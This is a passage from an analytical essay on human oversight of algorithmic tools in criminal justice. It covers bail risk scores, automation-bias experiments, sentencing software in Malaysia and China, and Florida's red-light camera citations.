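Replacing judges with an algorithm need not increase racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce missed court dates, detention and racial disparities at the same time. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps among equally risky people than the tool did, and the judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer.

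The case for the algorithm is much weaker where the law requires judges to consider more than a prediction. Both teams chose bail because the judges they studied were supposed to consider little except the risk of misconduct. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also count, as did youth in Virginia.

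Many people also think that a defendant has a right to be heard by another human being. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered accuracy, participation and the duty to give reasons as possible grounds for such a right, and concluded that none of them justifies it in general. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Predictions are well calibrated when they match results, so that about 20 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent get into trouble.

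The five-minute hearings support part of Huq's argument, because a defendant gains little from a human decision made before he speaks. But a tool that is well calibrated for people with similar records can still be wrong about a defendant who missed court because he was in hospital, if it ignores the reason. He needs someone who can listen to his explanation and change the result. This is a reason to improve hearings as well as to keep judges, since a judge who has already decided cannot give him that chance either.

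Responsibility is harder to assign to an algorithm than to a judge. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against the decision. If a tool decided, the legislature could answer for its cut-off, but nobody would have considered whether this particular person should be in jail. However, appeals make judges only partly accountable. An appeal can correct one bad override, but a judge may never learn that their overrides are poor on average, because no single case shows this.

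Replacing judges entirely with the tool would also make it harder to check. Researchers can estimate how detained people would have behaved only because some judges release people whom others would jail. If the tool decided every case, everyone above the risk cut-off would stay in jail, and a court could keep detaining people because of mistaken predictions without discovering the error.

The number of people a court releases may matter more than whether a judge or an algorithm makes the predictions. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm while keeping judges' current release rates would prevent about 300 incidents a year, worth roughly $2.8 million. Releasing every defendant, which requires no algorithm, would free about 1,950 more people a year and bring in about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. Incidents would rise, by their estimates, from about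 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, and a city would have to decide whether to accept the increase.

### Limits on overrides

Courts could restrict overrides without abolishing them. Rambachan's 2022 version simulated a rule that replaced judges only where they had made systematic mistakes at the extremes of predicted risk. Results were at least as good as with the judges alone, and up to 20 per cent better on a measure that combined missed court dates with the number of people in jail. That figure uses the least favourable assumptions about detained defendants that the data allow. Letting the algorithm decide every case had mixed effects, and could make the outcome up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weight given to detention.

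A court could adopt the automatic release of the safest defendants more easily than the whole rule, because wrong predictions would leave few people worse off. Automatically detaining the riskiest defendants is much harder to defend, because 44 per cent of the released New Yorkers in the top 1 per cent of predicted risk did not miss court. A judge should at least have to review those cases.

Another proposal would allow overrides only to judges with a good record. Skill does seem to last. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' results in the first and second halves of the period had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs. The average judge in their data released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 15 per cent, chance alone could move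 that judge's rate by about three percentage points in either direction, more than the 2.4 points that separated the average judge from the tool. A court that ranked its judges after three years would therefore misjudge some of them, and would let some bad judges override the tool while barring some good ones.

It also could not choose them by their background. Experience, a law degree, political affiliation and work as a prosecutor did not predict who did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that is an average and a poor reason to restrict a particular judge. Defendants would also have reason to object if their judge's power to override the algorithm depended on the rota.

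Requiring a second opinion is more practical. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city already need a supervisor's approval before they recommend departing from the tool, which they do in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention, but judges need no approval. A court could ask a second judge to confirm any decision to detain someone whom the tool would release, so that one judge's careless override would no longer be enough to jail a low-risk defendant. Judges would remain free to be more lenient than the tool. They could therefore still release dangerous people, and their leniency could still vary by race, as it did in Kentucky.

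Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching weaker judges what the better ones do, such as considering what a defendant can afford before setting bail. They base this on survey answers and past decisions. A court could test the training by giving it to half of its judges first and comparing the results.

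## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

Court records show what judges decided after receiving a score, but seldom whether the score changed their minds. Researchers can test that directly by giving people the same case with a different score, or with none. In most of these experiments, members of the public predict whether real defendants went on to reoffend. The results suggest that people shift their predictions towards a machine's, even when it is false, and are bad at judging when to trust it. There is far less evidence that judges trust such tools too much.

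### From cockpits to courtrooms

The concept of automation bias comes from research on pilots and industrial plant operators, who rely on automatic systems to warn them when something goes wrong. It covers two kinds of error. A pilot makes an error of commission if he shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning that his other instruments contradict. He makes an error of omission if he overlooks a fuel leak because no warning light came on.

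A camera reviewer can make only errors of commission, but a bail judge can also make errors of omission. She makes an error of commission if she detains a man because of a high score when the file shows that his missed court date was a clerk's mistake. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a threat in the police report because the score is low.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, a related problem that occurs when people's other tasks compete with the automated system for their attention. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent it. If the same is true in court, a day of training or a requirement that a second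 person sign off may help less than officials hope.

A judge cannot check whether a defendant's risk is really 40 per cent in the way a pilot can often check whether a cockpit fire alarm is correct. Most experiments with risk scores measure how far people move towards a score and whether their predictions improve. They do not test for automation bias in the strict sense, because they give participants no evidence that a particular score is wrong.

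### Predictions with and without a score

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen built a risk tool from the records of released felony defendants in 40 large American counties. It used age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to those of the PSA and COMPAS. Green and Chen recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 554 who had passed checks on attention and understanding.

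Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. A randomly chosen group of 304 participants also saw the tool's estimate. All the defendants had been free before trial, so Green and Chen knew whether each one had missed court or been arrested again.

Participants earned money according to a score between 0 and 1, calculated as 1 minus the square of the gap between the estimate and the outcome. An estimate of 30 per cent scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the predicted event did not happen and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it did. The false positive rates in the table use a cut-off of 50 per cent.

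| Who made the prediction | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants who saw the tool's estimates closed almost 60 per cent of the gap in average score between unaided guessing and the tool. Copying the tool would have raised their average score further. On the 25 cases each participant judged, 64 per cent scored lower than the tool and 24 per cent scored higher. With so few cases, some of the 24 per cent were probably lucky.

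None of these scores is impressive. About 30 per cent of the defendants in the full data got into trouble. If the rate was the same among the 500 whose profiles appeared in the experiment, a participant who entered 30 per cent every time, without reading the profiles, would have scored about 0.79. That is better than the unaided participants and about as good as those with the tool. Some of the tool's benefit may have come from correcting overestimates of risk. Where its estimate was lower than the unaided group's average, the gap averaged 25 points, compared with 11 points where it was higher.

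Green and Chen also asked participants how well they thought they had done. Participants who were more confident had performed worse. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. These findings are a problem for the argument that risk scores are acceptable because judges can tell when to rely on them.

Participants could, however, generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them. This slightly supports Judge Horne's statement in *Loomis* that the COMPAS scores had not changed his sentence. But noticing a general influence over 25 cases is easier than knowing whether a score changed one decision.

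Green and Chen measured the tool's influence by comparing participants' average estimates with and without it. Suppose that people who have not seen the tool's estimate put a defendant's risk at 40 per cent on average, the tool's estimate is 60, and people who have seen it say 52. Seeing the tool's estimate has moved the average 12 of the 20 points towards it, an influence of 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgement. That weight was not excessive, because the tool predicted better than they did.

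### Small changes and false scores

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found a much smaller effect. Their participants, also members of the public, read 50 cases from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years. After each answer they saw a computer program's prediction and could change their own. They knew that the program's predictions were correct for 68 per cent of defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases.

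That figure understates the program's influence, because participants who already agreed with it had nothing to change. For someone who disagreed with it in 15 cases, three or four changes would be about a quarter of those possible. Participants had also just committed to a yes or no answer, which they could still see. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment had made no earlier estimate, so they could move 10 points towards the tool without reversing an answer.

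The advice mainly moved people towards predicting no new crime. The researchers had expected this because they thought the presumption of innocence would make people more willing to accept favourable predictions. But the favourable predictions were less reliable. The program predicted that 18 of the 50 defendants would reoffend, 24 did, and three quarters of its errors were false negatives. It was therefore wrong for 9 of the 32 people it expected not to reoffend, and for 3 of the 18 it expected to reoffend. A court might still prefer this balance of errors, since it keeps fewer people in jail unnecessarily.

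These experiments used genuine predictions, but another pair of researchers altered COMPAS scores to see whether people would correct for the error. They showed one group of participants the scores of 40 real Florida defendants raised by three points, and another group the same scores lowered by three, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. On average, the group shown the raised scores rated the defendants' risk at 5.96 out of 10, and the group shown the lowered scores rated it at 3.88.

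Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. The false scores for any defendant differed by at most six points between the groups, and the participants' own ratings differed by about two, so at least a third of the artificial difference remained in their ratings. A score can evidently shift people's ratings without making their predictions more accurate. In an earlier study, the same researchers showed people genuine COMPAS scores and found no significant change in accuracy. Participants were right in 54 per cent of cases without the scores and 51 per cent with them, while COMPAS alone was right in 65 per cent.

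Legal training does not protect against anchoring. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled a pair of rigged dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number chose five months on average, while those who rolled a high number chose eight. Unlike the dice, a risk score contains some information about the defendant, so judges have more reason to be influenced by it, including when it is wrong.

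### Advice that fits a stereotype

The average influence of advice can hide large differences in how people use it for different defendants. Researchers test for this selective adherence by checking whether the same advice affects decisions about one group more than another.

The profiles in Green and Chen's experiment gave each defendant's race, which the tool did not use. When the tool's estimate was lower than the unaided group's average, it had about the same influence for black and white defendants. When the estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also adjusted the tool's estimate upwards more often for black defendants.

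| Participants who saw the tool's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a higher estimate than the tool | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Gave the same estimate | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Gave a lower estimate than the tool | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the black defendants. The tool had already counted these facts, so participants were counting them twice, as Judge Horne had to some extent in *Loomis*. Race itself did not explain the differences in the table once Green and Chen accounted for other facts in the profiles. A judge who double counts in this way can therefore widen a racial gap without treating race as a reason.

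Race did directly affect how much people raised their estimates when the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided average. The average increase was 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Green and Chen describe the tool's influence as 25.9 per cent stronger for black defendants, which makes the difference sound larger than it was. The tool improved the accuracy of predictions about equally for both groups, but even with its help the false positive rate was 18.3 per cent for black defendants and 9.0 per cent for white ones.

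A series of Dutch experiments outside the courts tested automation bias and selective adherence separately. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. Members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

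The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This was shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. That is plausible, but nobody had run the same test on officials before the scandal, so they may already have differed from the public. If the researchers are right, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

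"No automation bias" here means only that people did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They might still defer too much to both. Judges relied on human advice before risk tools became common. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. Copying a wrong risk score can still harm a defendant, even if the judge would otherwise have copied the prosecutor.

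Virginia's courts provide some evidence that real judges use advice selectively. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the sentencing tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but black offenders received longer ones. The review treats this as a possible sign of bias against people outside the judge's own group. This evidence is less conclusive than an experiment because judges may have known things about the offenders that the data did not include.

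### From lay participants to judges

Experiments show that automation bias can occur, but they do not show that it is common in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk tools or use them as mental shortcuts. They point to frequent overrides in American courts and to Virginia, where the tool's influence declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were becoming complacent. Their review is selective and mostly covers the United States, and they say that the field needs more long-term studies.

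Their conclusion convincingly answers the fear that judges will simply obey the tool. It is less convincing on automation bias, which concerns cases where the score is wrong and other information shows why. A judge who overrides half of all recommendations because he is stricter than the tool may still accept a score based on somebody else's conviction. Court data rarely identify such errors. The miscalculated sentencing guidelines that Albright mentions are an exception, and they did affect sentences.

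Researchers can introduce known errors in these experiments, but they mostly test people other than the experts who make the real decisions. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that online participants are not representative of experts and only make predictions, whereas judges make decisions. It still describes such experiments as useful for finding general patterns, and suggests that participants' accuracy could serve as a benchmark for experts' accuracy.

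Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay participants on the grounds that judges differ in their experience of risk tools and come from places with different attitudes to bail, which could distort the results. But in an experiment with judges, random assignment would spread those differences across the groups. A better defence is that hundreds of members of the public are much easier to recruit than hundreds of judges.

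Lay participants could rely on a tool more than judges do, because they have no experience of bail decisions and so have little reason to trust their own judgement over a number. They could also rely on it less, because they had only one task and a short list of relevant facts. A judge may have to deal with police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments while the next defendant waits, and such competing demands produce complacency. Half of Green and Chen's participants finished the whole task in 12 minutes or less, so they were hardly careful, but they had no other demands on their attention.

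The stakes in Green and Chen's experiment were also very different from those in court, since participants could lose at most eight cents on a bad prediction. Green and Chen cite earlier research on the "moral buffer", the distance that an automated tool can put between people and the consequences of their actions, making them feel less responsible. A small payment cannot reproduce this effect. Albright's account of bail in Kentucky, where a recommendation may have protected judges from blame, suggests that responsibility matters more in court than it could in an online task.

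Oversight can fail even if real judges seldom follow the tools too closely, because a judge who ignores good advice also makes avoidable mistakes. Of the 156 participants who told Green and Chen how they had used the tool, the ten who followed it completely had the highest average score, at 0.81, and the nine who ignored it had the lowest, at 0.77. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the real judges they studied made worse predictions than the tool they were overriding.

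Judges who follow advice selectively cause a different kind of harm, because their mistakes mainly hurt one group. A judge can be right to override the advice even when this makes the prediction worse, if the law gives another reason to do so, as with Virginia's leniency towards young offenders. There is no such justification for giving a black defendant a higher estimate than a white defendant with the same record.

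### Tests of possible remedies

Making people follow a tool more or less often does little good unless they can tell which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose a participant and a tool disagree in 20 yes-or-no cases, and the tool is right in 12 of them. The participant gets 8 right by always ignoring the tool, 12 by always following it, and about 10 by tossing a coin. To do better than 12, the participant has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

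Researchers have tried several ways of improving how people use advice:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | No effect on bail decisions |
| Learning after each case whether the defendant reoffended | People were no more likely to follow the advice |
| Payment for correct predictions, or for avoiding false positives or false negatives | No greater response to the advice |
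| Payment for following the advice | People followed it more |
| Training or instructions, in earlier research on automation | Did not prevent automation bias |

The result for deciding first comes from the experiment on Wisconsin's written cautions. In Green and Chen's study, the 58 participants who said they had made their own judgement before considering the tool's estimate scored 0.79 on average, the same as the 79 who had used the estimate as their starting point. Participants chose their own methods, so this is not a proper test. A written provisional decision could still help an appeal court, but these results give no reason to expect it to improve judges' predictions.

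Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended, so that they might see the tool's mistakes and learn when to trust it. The participants became no more likely to follow its advice, even when most of it had been correct in the early cases. Feedback may still improve people's own predictions. Lay participants did well in an experiment by Dressel and Farid, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute this to the immediate feedback they received, because people in similar experiments without it did considerably worse. Courts could not give judges such complete feedback because of the selective labels problem.

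Paying people to follow the advice worked because it rewarded agreement, whether or not the advice was right. A court that assessed its judges by how often they agreed with a risk tool would create the same incentive. Its judges would override the tool less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they would have a reason to ignore errors they noticed.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research by Feng and Boyd-Graber on how different ways of explaining a machine's advice improve people's quiz answers. This evidence is harder to apply to courts, because a judge cannot recognise a future arrest the way a quiz player may recognise the right answer after seeing a clue. An explanation could still help a judge find a factual mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. She can correct such a mistake without being better than the tool at prediction.

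Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, propose giving advice only when it is likely to help the person making the decision. The software, rather than the judge, would determine when its advice was useful. This might avoid some of the difficulty people have in judging a tool's accuracy, but the gains could be as small as those Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated for selective use of the PSA in Dane County. Selective advice could also encourage errors of omission, because a judge used to seeing a score for dangerous defendants might take its absence as a sign that a defendant was safe.

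## Malaysia and China: software that proposes the sentence

Since 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have had software that proposes a specific sentence, such as ten months in prison, whereas a risk score leaves the judge to choose the penalty. A magistrate can adopt the proposal unchanged. China's top court has promoted related software that finds similar cases and warns when a draft judgment is inconsistent with them. Officials in both countries insist that the judge decides, but this depends partly on how difficult it is for the judge to disagree with the software.

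### How the Malaysian tool arrives at a term

Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company, developed the software with the judiciary. It first covered two offences, drug possession and rape. In *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, Liew reports that the courts chose these offences because they had plenty of data on them. DayakDaily's *AI aids Sarawak court in sentencing of 205 drugs, criminal cases* counted 203 early recommendations for drug possession in Sarawak and two for rape.

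The process has four steps:

1. The magistrate enters facts about the case. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) lists the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs.
2. The software compares these facts with earlier cases. At its launch it used Sabah and Sarawak cases from 2014 to 2019.
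3. It produces a recommended sentence.
4. The magistrate tells the prosecution and defence the result, according to Bernama, the national news agency, and then passes sentence.

Accounts differ on what the magistrate sees. Reports of the first hearing mention a single term in months, while the Oxford Institute describes a range. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) describes the recommendation as a percentage. A magistrate would need to know what that percentage meant, because "ten months, 60 per cent" could mean that six in ten similar offenders received ten months, or that the software was 60 per cent confident in its answer.

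Researchers can compare a risk score with later arrests, but no later event can confirm a proposed sentence, so the software can be accurate only in the sense that it matches what magistrates usually do. Suppose, hypothetically, that magistrates used to give 4 to 12 months for an offence, with an average of 8. If the software proposes 8 and every magistrate moves halfway towards it, sentences will run from 6 to 10 months. They will be more consistent, but the average will still be 8, even if that was always too harsh.

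Some of the inputs are also hard to defend. The PSA has no questions about nationality or marriage. Sabah and Sarawak's Chief Judge, Abang Iskandar, told Liew that the software also considers gender and past acquittals. Unless he meant convictions, it is hard to see why an acquittal should affect a later sentence. The company removed race from the model, but nationality or occupation could partly stand in for it. Sanghvi and colleagues note that the software records a rape victim's psychological distress only as "yes" or "no", so the magistrate has to account for its severity herself.

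### Public Prosecutor v Denis P Modili

The first legal objection came on the day the courts began using the tool, 19 February 2020. Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, had pleaded guilty in Kota Kinabalu to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. He was already serving eight months for taking drugs. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for less than five months, and the software proposed ten. The magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, imposed twelve, to run concurrently with the earlier sentence.

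Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reports Hamid's argument that a court should consider only the material presented to it. He said that using the software breached Article 5(1) of the Federal Constitution, which allows the state to take away someone's liberty only in accordance with law, and Article 8(1), which guarantees equality before the law. He accepted that the magistrate could ignore the recommendation but feared that it would influence her anyway. According to New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), Kakayun replied that the software would help her decide and that it used data based on both sides' arguments.

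Kakayun went above the proposal to deter other offenders, so she clearly did not accept it automatically. But this does not answer Hamid's objection, because she may have started from ten months and adjusted upwards, as people did in the anchoring experiments. Nobody knows what she would have imposed if the defence's five months had been the only figure before her. The High Court later reduced the sentence without giving reasons, so the appeal left the constitutional objection unanswered.

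Hamid also represented Christopher Moinol, the other man sentenced with the software's help that day. Moinol had 0.16 grams of the same drug, 16 times as much as Modili, yet the software proposed nine months, and Kakayun followed it. Modili's other drug case might explain the difference, but Hamid could not check, because the model was confidential. The courts' AI committee confirmed this in an interview for Mohd Nizam's law dissertation, *Seeing Eye to AI* (2021), and said that the judiciary planned to own the model in future so that defendants could see how it worked. Until then, Malaysian defendants, like Loomis in Wisconsin, could not examine the software used in their sentencing.

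David Wong, then the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, thought that announcing the software's proposed sentence early would help defendants, because they could learn their likely sentence before deciding whether to maintain a guilty plea. This works only if magistrates stay close to the proposal, since a defendant who pleaded guilty expecting ten months would have reason to complain about getting twelve.

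### Following the tool in a third of cases

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, studied the pilot in 2020. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the institute found judges followed the recommendation in a third of cases. Some judges gave a lower sentence because of mitigating factors, and others gave a higher one because they thought the proposed sentence was too weak a deterrent.

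The one-third figure may understate the tool's influence, because a magistrate is less likely to match a term in months than a recommendation to release or detain. Two magistrates working independently would often choose slightly different terms for the same offender. A magistrate who moved from five months to nine after seeing a proposal of ten would count as having departed from it, although the proposal might have nearly doubled the sentence. To measure the tool's effect, researchers would need to know how often magistrates chose the proposed term without seeing it. The Dane County trial measured the equivalent for bail.

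Four cases for which both the proposal and the sentence are known show the same mixture of agreement and departure.

| Case | Software's proposal | Magistrate's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Modili, 2020: 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months |
| Moinol, 2020: 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months |
| Adrian Kheung, 2021: causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit |
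| Sukerdi, appeal decided in 2025: 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months |

Sukerdi argued on appeal that the ten-month sentence the software recommended was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had considered everything relevant and applied the right principles. In the passage that the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice quotes, the court treats the sentence as the magistrate's own. That is correct in law, but it means an appeal can be decided without anyone examining how the software arrived at its figure. Sanghvi and colleagues find no settled answer to who would compensate a person wrongly sentenced because the software miscalculated.

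### From Borneo to the rest of Malaysia

In July 2021 the Federal Court's Chief Registrar announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia would use the tool too. The Star's *AI sentencing guideline to be implemented this month in the peninsula* (2021) quoted the registrar's office as calling the tool only "a quick guide and reference". The first phase covered 20 offences, eight of them under the Road Transport Act. A second phase was to add 30 more, and a third was to cover the other offences recorded in the courts' electronic system.

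The Oxford Institute reports that sentencing recommendations for peninsular Malaysia were based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur might therefore mistake what was normal on Borneo for the national standard. Judges in Wisconsin at least receive a written caution that COMPAS relies on a national sample. The Malaysian Bar Council complained that it had received no guidelines and that criminal lawyers had no chance to comment.

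In April 2022, the Chief Justice's spokesperson still called the tool a trial. By June 2025, the authorities were extending it across the peninsula, according to the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), which announces a study of judges' and magistrates' views of it. The Oxford Institute found that, as of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings and no compulsory training for judges. The government was consulting on a general AI bill, but its published plans did not mention criminal procedure.

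Wong had assured reporters that the software would make sentencing consistent. The Khazanah figure and the four cases cannot show whether it did. Testing this would require comparing how much sentences for similar offences varied before and after 2020, preferably with courts that did not yet have the tool as a control group.

### Chinese courts and deviation warnings

China's national policy rules out the "AI judges" that press reports, including Chandran's, sometimes refer to. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2022, states that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the people who make a judgment remain responsible for it. Users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. The document is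 guidance, and China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

The opinion encourages several tools that bear on sentencing, including some that help judges find similar cases and draft documents, and one that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual range. In outline, such software extracts facts from the file, such as the charge, the value stolen and whether the defendant confessed. It then retrieves earlier judgments with similar facts and works out the typical sentence. It can show this to the judge as a suggestion, or check her draft and flag it if the sentence is too far from the norm.

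The usefulness of a warning depends on which cases the software treats as similar. Suppose it finds 50 thefts of about the same value, with an average sentence of 10 months, and flags a judge's draft sentence of 5 months. The judge may have been careless or corrupt, or the thief may have repaid the victim and the software did not account for repayment when it selected the 50 cases. The warning is a reason to reread the file, but it does not show that the sentence is wrong.

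The opinion lists deviation warnings under court management, alongside tools to detect irregular conduct and corruption. It also allows supervisors, as well as judges, to use AI output as a reference. Svetlicinii (2022), in *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*, an opinion article for China's state broadcaster, says one purpose of the policy is protection from corruption and undue influence. An alert could expose a judge who took a bribe for a light sentence, but it could also give a supervisor a chance to pressure a judge who had good reasons for a light sentence.

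A judge has the right to decline the software's help, but refusing to look at a suggested sentence does little to protect her independence if the software still checks her draft and reports it to someone else.

State media have focused on the policy's goals. Cao (2022), in *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector*, reports that the targets are a competent AI system for the courts by 2025 and a better regulated one by 2030. Neither these targets nor the opinion can show how often judges change a draft after a warning, or whether the new sentence is fairer.

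### The price of disagreeing

The Canadian legal scholar Vincent Chiao has proposed sentencing software much like Malaysia's, with the added rule that judges who depart from the prediction must explain what makes the case unusual. According to Mohd Nizam's account of the proposal, this would stop judges from rubber-stamping the software's predictions. But the rule could easily encourage rubber-stamping, because judges who follow the prediction don't have to write an explanation.

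Suppose a magistrate has 20 people to sentence in a day and needs ten minutes to explain each departure from the software's proposal. She would choose a different term in eight cases, so explaining every departure would take 80 minutes. She will probably override only the two proposals that seem badly wrong and accept the other six, which differ from her own choice by only a month or so. Her override rate drops from 40 to 10 per cent although she has not changed her mind about anyone, and six people serve a term that she thought slightly wrong.

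A supervisor's alert has a similar effect around its threshold. If software flags any sentence more than 20 per cent away from an average of 10 months, a judge who thinks 6 months is right can avoid attention by imposing 8. Her sentence then becomes one of the past cases that the software uses for later comparisons. Chiao expects judges' departures to keep such a system up to date, but this fails if the system discourages departures.

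Junior judges have the most to lose from standing out. "The AI acts like a senior judge," Hamid told Chandran, and he worried that young magistrates would accept its answer without question. The early Malaysian figures do not support this worry, since judges departed from most recommendations. But nobody expected obedience in the pilot, so it is a weak test of how magistrates would behave if departures counted against them.

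Judges who never have to explain themselves cause a different injustice. Wong asked why one offender should go to prison for a year while another pays a fine for the same crime. If the only answer is that they appeared before different judges, the first has been wronged, even if each sentence was lawful. Requiring judges to explain their sentences helps to distinguish this disparity from one that reflects real differences between offenders. Modili's case shows why both courts need this duty. Kakayun at least said why she went above ten months, but the High Court changed the sentence without explaining why, so Modili and every later magistrate had to guess.

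Courts could keep the benefit and remove most of the bias by requiring a short explanation for every sentence, including those that match the software's proposal. Agreeing with the software would then take as much work as departing from it. Writing the explanations would take time, but the software is supposed to save time. Abang Iskandar told Liew that reading the past cases submitted by lawyers takes at least an hour, while the software takes a few minutes. Supervisors could also review a random sample of all sentences, so that a judge who never departed from the proposals would face questions too.

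### Language models and written reasons

Written reasons are useful evidence only if the judge wrote them, or at least thought them through. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* reports that a Chinese court has adopted an AI system to help draft written judgments. Such a tool could produce a plausible explanation for any sentence within seconds. Departing from the software's proposed sentence would again take little effort, and the explanation would be poor evidence that anyone had considered the case.

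The clearest official rules from 2025 and 2026 concern lawyers. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court in China required a lawyer in a civil case to disclose the use of AI, then issued trial guidelines for everyone taking part in litigation. In July 2025 the Malaysian Bar told its members not to use generative AI to verify case law or predict outcomes.

Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, promised a practice direction on AI for lawyers and court officers within weeks, according to Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026). He was worried about fluent legal submissions that are completely wrong. He added that judges already have their own guidelines on AI, but the Oxford Institute's July 2026 survey lists only general codes of ethics for them. Those codes require independence and diligence but do not mention AI, so a defendant cannot learn from them whether a magistrate may let a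 language model draft the reasons for his sentence.

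## Florida: when an officer's click counts as a decision

A Florida officer who decides that a driver ran a red light only has to click "accept" on a screen, whereas a Malaysian magistrate who adopts the software's proposed sentence still has to pronounce it in court. Software then adds the officer's signature and badge number to the paperwork, and a private company sends it out without showing it to her again. The company's employees also choose which recordings she sees. Florida law let only officers issue these citations, the formal charges for traffic offences, so drivers asked the courts who had decided that an offence occurred. An appeal court ruled in 2014 that the company had, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the officer had.

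Both courts were interpreting the Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Act of 2010. The Act let cities use cameras at traffic lights and authorised trained officers to issue the citations. It did not prohibit "a review of information" by a city's employee or agent before the officer issued a citation. The courts disagreed about how much an agent could do as part of that review.

### From the camera to the citation

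The company in all the main cases was American Traffic Solutions (ATS), based in Arizona. Judge Wallace (2016), in *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh*, describes how it worked with one Florida city:

1. A camera linked to the traffic light takes one photograph of the vehicle behind the stop line and another of it in the intersection, along with a twelve-second video. The system also records the vehicle's speed and the timing of the light.
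2. An ATS employee checks that the recordings show the same vehicle and a readable number plate. She then applies the city's written rules and puts the event in a "working" queue for the police or a "non-working" queue.
3. An officer logs in under her own name and looks at the events in the working queue. She clicks "accept" if she finds probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the driver committed an offence.
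4. The software sends a notice of violation to the vehicle's registered owner.
5. If the owner does not respond in time, the software fills in a citation with the officer's electronic signature. A printing firm posts it to the owner, and the court receives a copy.

People do most of the sorting here, not image-recognition software, but the officer sees only filtered cases, as Australian reviewers do.

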